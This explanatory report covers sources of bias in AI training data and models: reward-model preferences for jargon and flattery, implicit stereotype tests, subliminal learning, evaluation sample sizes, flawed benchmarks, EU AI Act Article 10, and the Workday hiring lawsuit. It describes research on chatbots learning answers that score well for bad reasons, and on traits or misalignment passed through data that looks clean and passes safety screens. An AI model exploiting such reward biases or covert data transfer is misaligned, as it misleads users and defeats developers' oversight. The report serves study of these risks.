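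It isn't obvious what a politically clean dataset would contain. A developer could include equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents, or match the opinions of some country's voters. Equal numbers would also change the mix of sources, because more of the left-leaning pretraining documents came from major news outlets and more of the right-leaning ones from blogs. Ceron and colleagues suggest removing heavily politicized text instead, but they did not test this.

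### Why chatbots learn to like jargon

Training on preferences can add biases that have nothing to do with social groups. Developers usually can't ask people to judge every answer a chatbot gives in training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score s, and the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))).

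An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The chatbot then learns to give answers that score well, including any that score well for a bad reason.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then asked people which version they preferred. The reward models' rankings differed from the majority preference 39.4% of the time across the five features, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

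In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people slightly preferred it, choosing it 54.4% of the time. They may have done so because experts use technical terms and also give better answers. The choices alone don't show whether people were responding to the jargon or to the quality of the answer, so a reward model may learn to reward the jargon itself. In the controlled test, only the jargon changed, so it no longer indicated a better answer.

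The researchers then added training pairs in which a good answer ranked above a worse one that they had filled with jargon, padding or another of the features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because it fell sharply for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training them to penalize both increased the disagreement. As with reweighting, the developer has to know how large a bias is before correcting it.

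### Rejecting a stereotype and using it anyway

A chatbot may reject a stereotype when someone asks about it directly and still apply it elsewhere. Bai and colleagues introduced a test for this in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), based on a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. The chatbot receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families, and must write a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" beside each. Its score is

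share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1,

so 1 means that it followed the stereotype every time, 0 that it showed no pattern and −1 that it always did the opposite.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 showed little or no bias on ordinary benchmarks but a significant amount on this test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly found that models showed no bias when asked directly, but usually matched negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". A weakness of the test is that the model has to choose a name for every word, even if it would normally say that the question makes no sense.

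Newer chatbots often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gave models the word test with and without this step, using 15 stereotypes on which earlier models had shown consistent bias.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
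| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning helped two model families a lot and the other two hardly at all. For GPT, the researchers compared GPT-4.1 with a separate model, o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. They also tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not weaken those associations in the same way. Perhaps it helps some models detect stereotypes, which post-training has taught them to avoid, without removing the underlying associations.

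*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions they can decline to answer. In one story, two people talk in a park, and the model is asked who has trouble remembering things. When the story called one of them an old man, a small Llama model correctly replied that it couldn't tell. But when the story mentioned only that one person had wrinkles and the other had smooth skin, the model chose the person with wrinkles.

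Among the 11 models tested, those with publicly available weights were more than six times as biased when given such hints as when given explicit labels. Caste bias was the worst and gender bias the mildest. Telling the models to avoid bias, or to reason step by step, did not come close to removing the gap. Showing them a few worked examples cut the bias from hints by 79%, but caste bias was still four times as high as any other kind.

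Some of the gap may come from the format, since readers seem likely to treat wrinkles as a clue when a puzzle mentions them. The researchers also had to leave out race because people didn't agree on what any of the hints about it meant. Even so, a developer who tested these models only with explicit labels would have greatly underestimated their bias.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

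To clean a dataset, someone has to recognize what is wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a case in which there is nothing to recognize, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several models and animals. It has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love wolves, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
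2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on these lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before fine-tuning, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterward, in one version of the experiment, it mentioned them in 50.4%.

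The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to meaningless connections inside the model, which happen to link a fondness for an animal with certain digits. A student that starts out identical to the teacher has the same connections. The easiest way for it to learn to pick the teacher's numbers may be to shift its internal state as the instruction shifted the teacher's, which also gives it the fondness for wolves.

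*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this by finding the direction in which the instruction shifted the teacher's internal signals. Students picked up almost none of the trait when the researchers removed that shift while the teacher wrote its data, but they did pick it up when the researchers dropped the instruction and added the shift directly. A small number of digits carry most of the signal for the trait, those where a teacher with the instruction and a model without it would write different ones. Nief and colleagues cite a study in which leaving those digits out of training eliminated the effect.

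Whether such a dataset is biased therefore depends on which model learns from it. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as a condition. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a developer who checks only for the teacher's own trait could miss the change. The data can also be solutions to programming problems instead of numbers, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes. Screening can fail in other settings too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Anthropic, October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make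 a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

Subliminal learning is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. In the wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

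The transfer also depended on the text before the question. In training, the numbers had followed a standard opening that introduced the student as Qwen. When the researchers left this opening out of the test, the student mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers. Preferences for some animals did not transfer at all, and no preferences transferred in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

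## How can bias be tested for, and what does the law require of the data?

Nobody could have found the bias in the wolf experiment by reading the lists of numbers, so developers have to test the trained model as well as inspect its data. They usually test it on cases they held back from training, but those cases often share the training data's faults.

### When the test set shares the fault

Barocas and colleagues warn in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that such a test will not reveal a bias in the sample. Their example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. Its advice was to send patients with asthma home, although they are at high risk. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care. Other records from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern,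 so a test on those records would have counted the advice as correct.

Biased labels have a similar effect, since a model that copies the assessors' mistakes gets a perfect score. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because it reduces only the random error.

### Evidence from outside the dataset

Developers can expose a shared fault by measuring the outcome in another way, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they checked a cost-based health algorithm against laboratory tests. The new measurement only has to cover a random sample. Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applicants. To estimate how many would have repaid, it could lend to 200 of them, chosen at random. If 100 repay, the repayment rate for all 4,000 is probably between 43% and 57%. The lender is left with 100 bad loans, and in some settings the harm from such a test would be too great. For example, a court can't release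 dangerous defendants at random to check a risk score.

In a paired test, the tester submits the same case twice, changing only the details that reveal the person's group, such as the name on a résumé. If the model's answer changes, those details caused the change. The test doesn't require knowing the actual outcome, and outsiders can run it without seeing the model or its data. However, Barocas and colleagues note that outsiders then struggle to find the source of the bias, and that most such audits have covered consumer websites.

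A model can pass a paired test and still be biased. The health algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The test can also miss bias that comes from clues the tester leaves unchanged, such as a college or a sports team. A model that uses race to correct for poorer records about one group would fail the test, even if the correction made its predictions more accurate for that group.

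Some problems appear only in a trial with real cases. In testing, Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged people in two groups at almost the same rate, but in a live pilot a few months later it treated the groups unequally. A trial also shows how staff respond to the model's advice. If the cases the model handles are chosen at random, its results can be compared fairly with existing practice, though not with an unbiased standard. The Los Angeles police trial did this by randomly choosing the days on which the model was used.

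### How many cases does a test need?

Most of these tests compare results by subgroup, and small subgroups make the comparison unreliable. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true error rates for two groups. The number of cases needed from each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two common requirements. If the groups have equal error rates, the test should find a difference no more than 5% of the time (the 5% significance level). If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, it should detect the difference 80% of the time (80% power).

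| True error rates | Cases needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 6.4% | 910 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,210 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,490 |

With only 200 cases per group, a test would detect the gap between 10% and 6.4% about one time in four. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the tester reports the number of cases. This applies to the Home Office's statement that its new face recognition algorithm had no statistically significant bias.

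Measuring some error rates takes even more people. If the hypothetical lender wants to compare how often its model refuses people who would repay, it can use only those people in the comparison. To find 900 of them in each group, it needs 1,500 applicants from group A, where 60% repay, and 2,250 from group B, where 40% do. It also needs to know which applicants would repay.

Testing many subgroups also increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats everyone equally. A stricter level prevents most false alarms, but raises the number of cases needed from the 910 in the table to about 1,730.

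Paired tests need fewer cases because both versions describe the same person. Suppose a hiring tool rejects both versions of a résumé in 6% of pairs, only group B's version in 4%, and only group A's version in 0.4%. It therefore rejects 10% of B's résumés and 6.4% of A's. This is the same gap as before, but about 260 pairs are enough to detect it.

### Adding a known bias

Researchers face the same difficulty when they test methods for reducing bias. They usually train and test on a dataset they think is biased, without knowing exactly how, so they can't tell whether a method has brought the predictions closer to the truth.

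Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, started with student records from a Portuguese course and two Open University courses, in which male and female students had similar pass rates. They treated these records as fair and made copies to which they added a bias of known kind and size. They then trained models on the biased copies, with and without eight methods for reducing bias, and tested them on both the biased and the fair versions.

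To bias the labels, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from male students' scores, added some random noise and applied the pass mark again. If scores run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a bias of 0.3 takes 3 points off, so a male student who scored 12 is recorded as failing unless the noise raises his score back to the pass mark. To bias the selection, they removed male students at random, mainly male students with low scores, or both successful male students and unsuccessful female students.

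The table shows results from the Open University science course. The selection bias here is the last kind, which makes male students look worse.

| Bias in the data | Method | On the biased test set | On the fair test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Reverse uncertain decisions in men's favor | Looks poor | Among the best |
| Wrong labels | Leave sex out of the features | Looks good | Much less accurate |
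| Skewed selection | Reweight the cases, or leave sex out | Less accurate and no fairer | Fairer and more accurate |
| Skewed selection | Reverse uncertain decisions until both sexes pass equally often | Looks fairer | Biased against women |

The ordinary test was misleading in every row of the table. Reversing uncertain decisions worked well for one kind of bias but caused a new bias with the other, so a developer needs to know what is wrong with the data before choosing a remedy. Wrong labels distorted accuracy and the gaps in error rates, but not the gap in average predictions, because that measure doesn't use the labels. Skewed selection distorted all five of the study's measures.

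Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on fair test sets. Researchers often report that making a model fairer makes it less accurate, but when the labels are biased, a fairer model's predictions differ from those labels more often, and an ordinary test counts each difference as a mistake.

Selection bias generally harmed the tests more than the models. When the features were informative and data was plentiful, models learned the right patterns from all but the most distorted samples. Removing male students at random had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset. These results support Ceccon and colleagues' advice to save scarce, carefully labelled data for testing, provided that the remaining training data is good enough.

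The experiment depends on the original records being fair, which nobody can prove. It also covers only students, in groups with nearly equal pass rates, so the results may not carry over to cases where groups really differ. Ordinary developers have no fair version of the data to test on, so outside evidence matters.

### Three flawed benchmarks

Much research on fair models uses the same three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German credit. Legast and colleagues note that the source and extent of the bias in such datasets are unclear. They also cite several detailed critiques and say that criticism of all three casts doubt on results based on them.

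Adult contains US census data from 1994, and the label is whether a person earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues point out that this threshold was unusually high for some groups. About 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more, so a model that always predicts $50,000 or less is correct for nearly nine in ten of them. A different threshold can change which method appears fairest.

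ProPublica's COMPAS data should show whether defendants reoffended within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. The dataset therefore contains too many reoffenders, which makes reoffending rates calculated from it too high. The mistake has little effect on the false-positive rates at the center of the public dispute.

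Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, found serious errors in the published explanation of the German credit dataset's codes. Many researchers have used the dataset to study sex discrimination, but one code covers both single men and women who are not single, so they can't reliably tell borrowers' sex from it.

### Does documenting a dataset help?

Better documentation might have prevented some of these mistakes. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, describe two common formats. A datasheet records where a dataset came from, how it was collected, what it contains and what it is for. A model card describes a trained model, including its training data, the conditions under which it was tested and its results for subgroups. Yalta and Yalta think both formats make individual datasets and models easier to understand, but that neither shows an organization which datasets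 to choose or how to combine them.

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while working with it. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and looked at what people noticed, so it didn't show that their models would treat groups more equally.

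A datasheet also depends on what its author understands. The developers of the health algorithm could have recorded its label accurately without realizing that the label disadvantaged Black patients.

### Regulating the data: Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups and setting in which the system will be used. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

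This standard requires data to be representative and correctly labelled only as far as possible. It does not require equal numbers from each group or data with no association between group and label. A lender could therefore comply with data that show different repayment rates between groups, if the difference is real.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

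One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that developers could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Until those are finished, developers have little guidance on what counts as "sufficiently representative" data.

To check for bias, developers often need to know people's race, religion or health, which EU privacy law normally protects. A new Article 4a in the amended Act lets developers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must record why other data would not work, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk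 systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, when a bias could threaten safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" condition. The condition protects people's privacy, but the duty to delete the data could make later checks for bias harder. After correcting a bias and deleting the data, a developer, such as a city in Amsterdam's position, would have to collect new data to check whether the bias had returned.

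Article 10 is best suited to finding missing groups and careless labelling. It could miss a bad proxy, such as accurate cost records used to measure illness. Developers must state what their data measure, which might reveal the problem if they recognize that cost and illness differ. Data that accurately record injustice could also meet Article 10's standard, although developers would have to examine the bias in them.

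Checking the data can't reveal a bias that comes from the threshold, the random seed or compression of the model. But European law has protections beyond Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data. The Act has separate rules on accuracy and on monitoring systems after release, and EU equality law forbids indirect discrimination.

### Regulating results: disparate impact in the United States

US employment law focuses more on results. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same purpose. In age cases, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable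 factor other than age.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it was below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, the ratio is 0.70, which is below 0.80 and would raise concern. At this stage it doesn't matter whether the gap came from the training data, the features or the threshold, which is an advantage over rules that cover only data. But Barocas and colleagues point out that a gap can also arise because groups differ in qualities the employer legitimately wants, and that outsiders often can't tell which explanation is right.

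*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched test of this law for AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. Some rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias, and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have revealed his race. Workday denies both the training claim and any discrimination.

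The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. It also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because the employers may have delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, HR Dive (2026) reported. Federal appeals courts for two other regions have held that they can't. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

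By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs had asked to represent much larger classes. Workday asked Lin on 10 November to reject those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments that employers make the decisions, that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants reported similar outcomes from employers that had not switched on the disputed features. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

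The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence of bias. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Workday has its own bias-testing data, but it can withhold them from the plaintiffs because the court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. The order did not repeal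 the law, so people like Mobley can still sue. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected private lawsuits and state agencies to take over much of the enforcement.

A comparison of selection rates, such as the four-fifths test, can miss serious bias. When half of each group was qualified, Haider and colleagues' admissions model would have passed that test, but their figures imply that it rejected about 27% of the qualified students in one group and 3% in the other.

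Biased labels can also help an employer defend an unfair tool. If managers underrate workers from one group, a model trained on those ratings will predict the managers' later ratings well. The employer could present that accuracy as evidence that the tool is job-related. To challenge this, applicants would need another measure of how well people do the job, which usually only the employer can collect.
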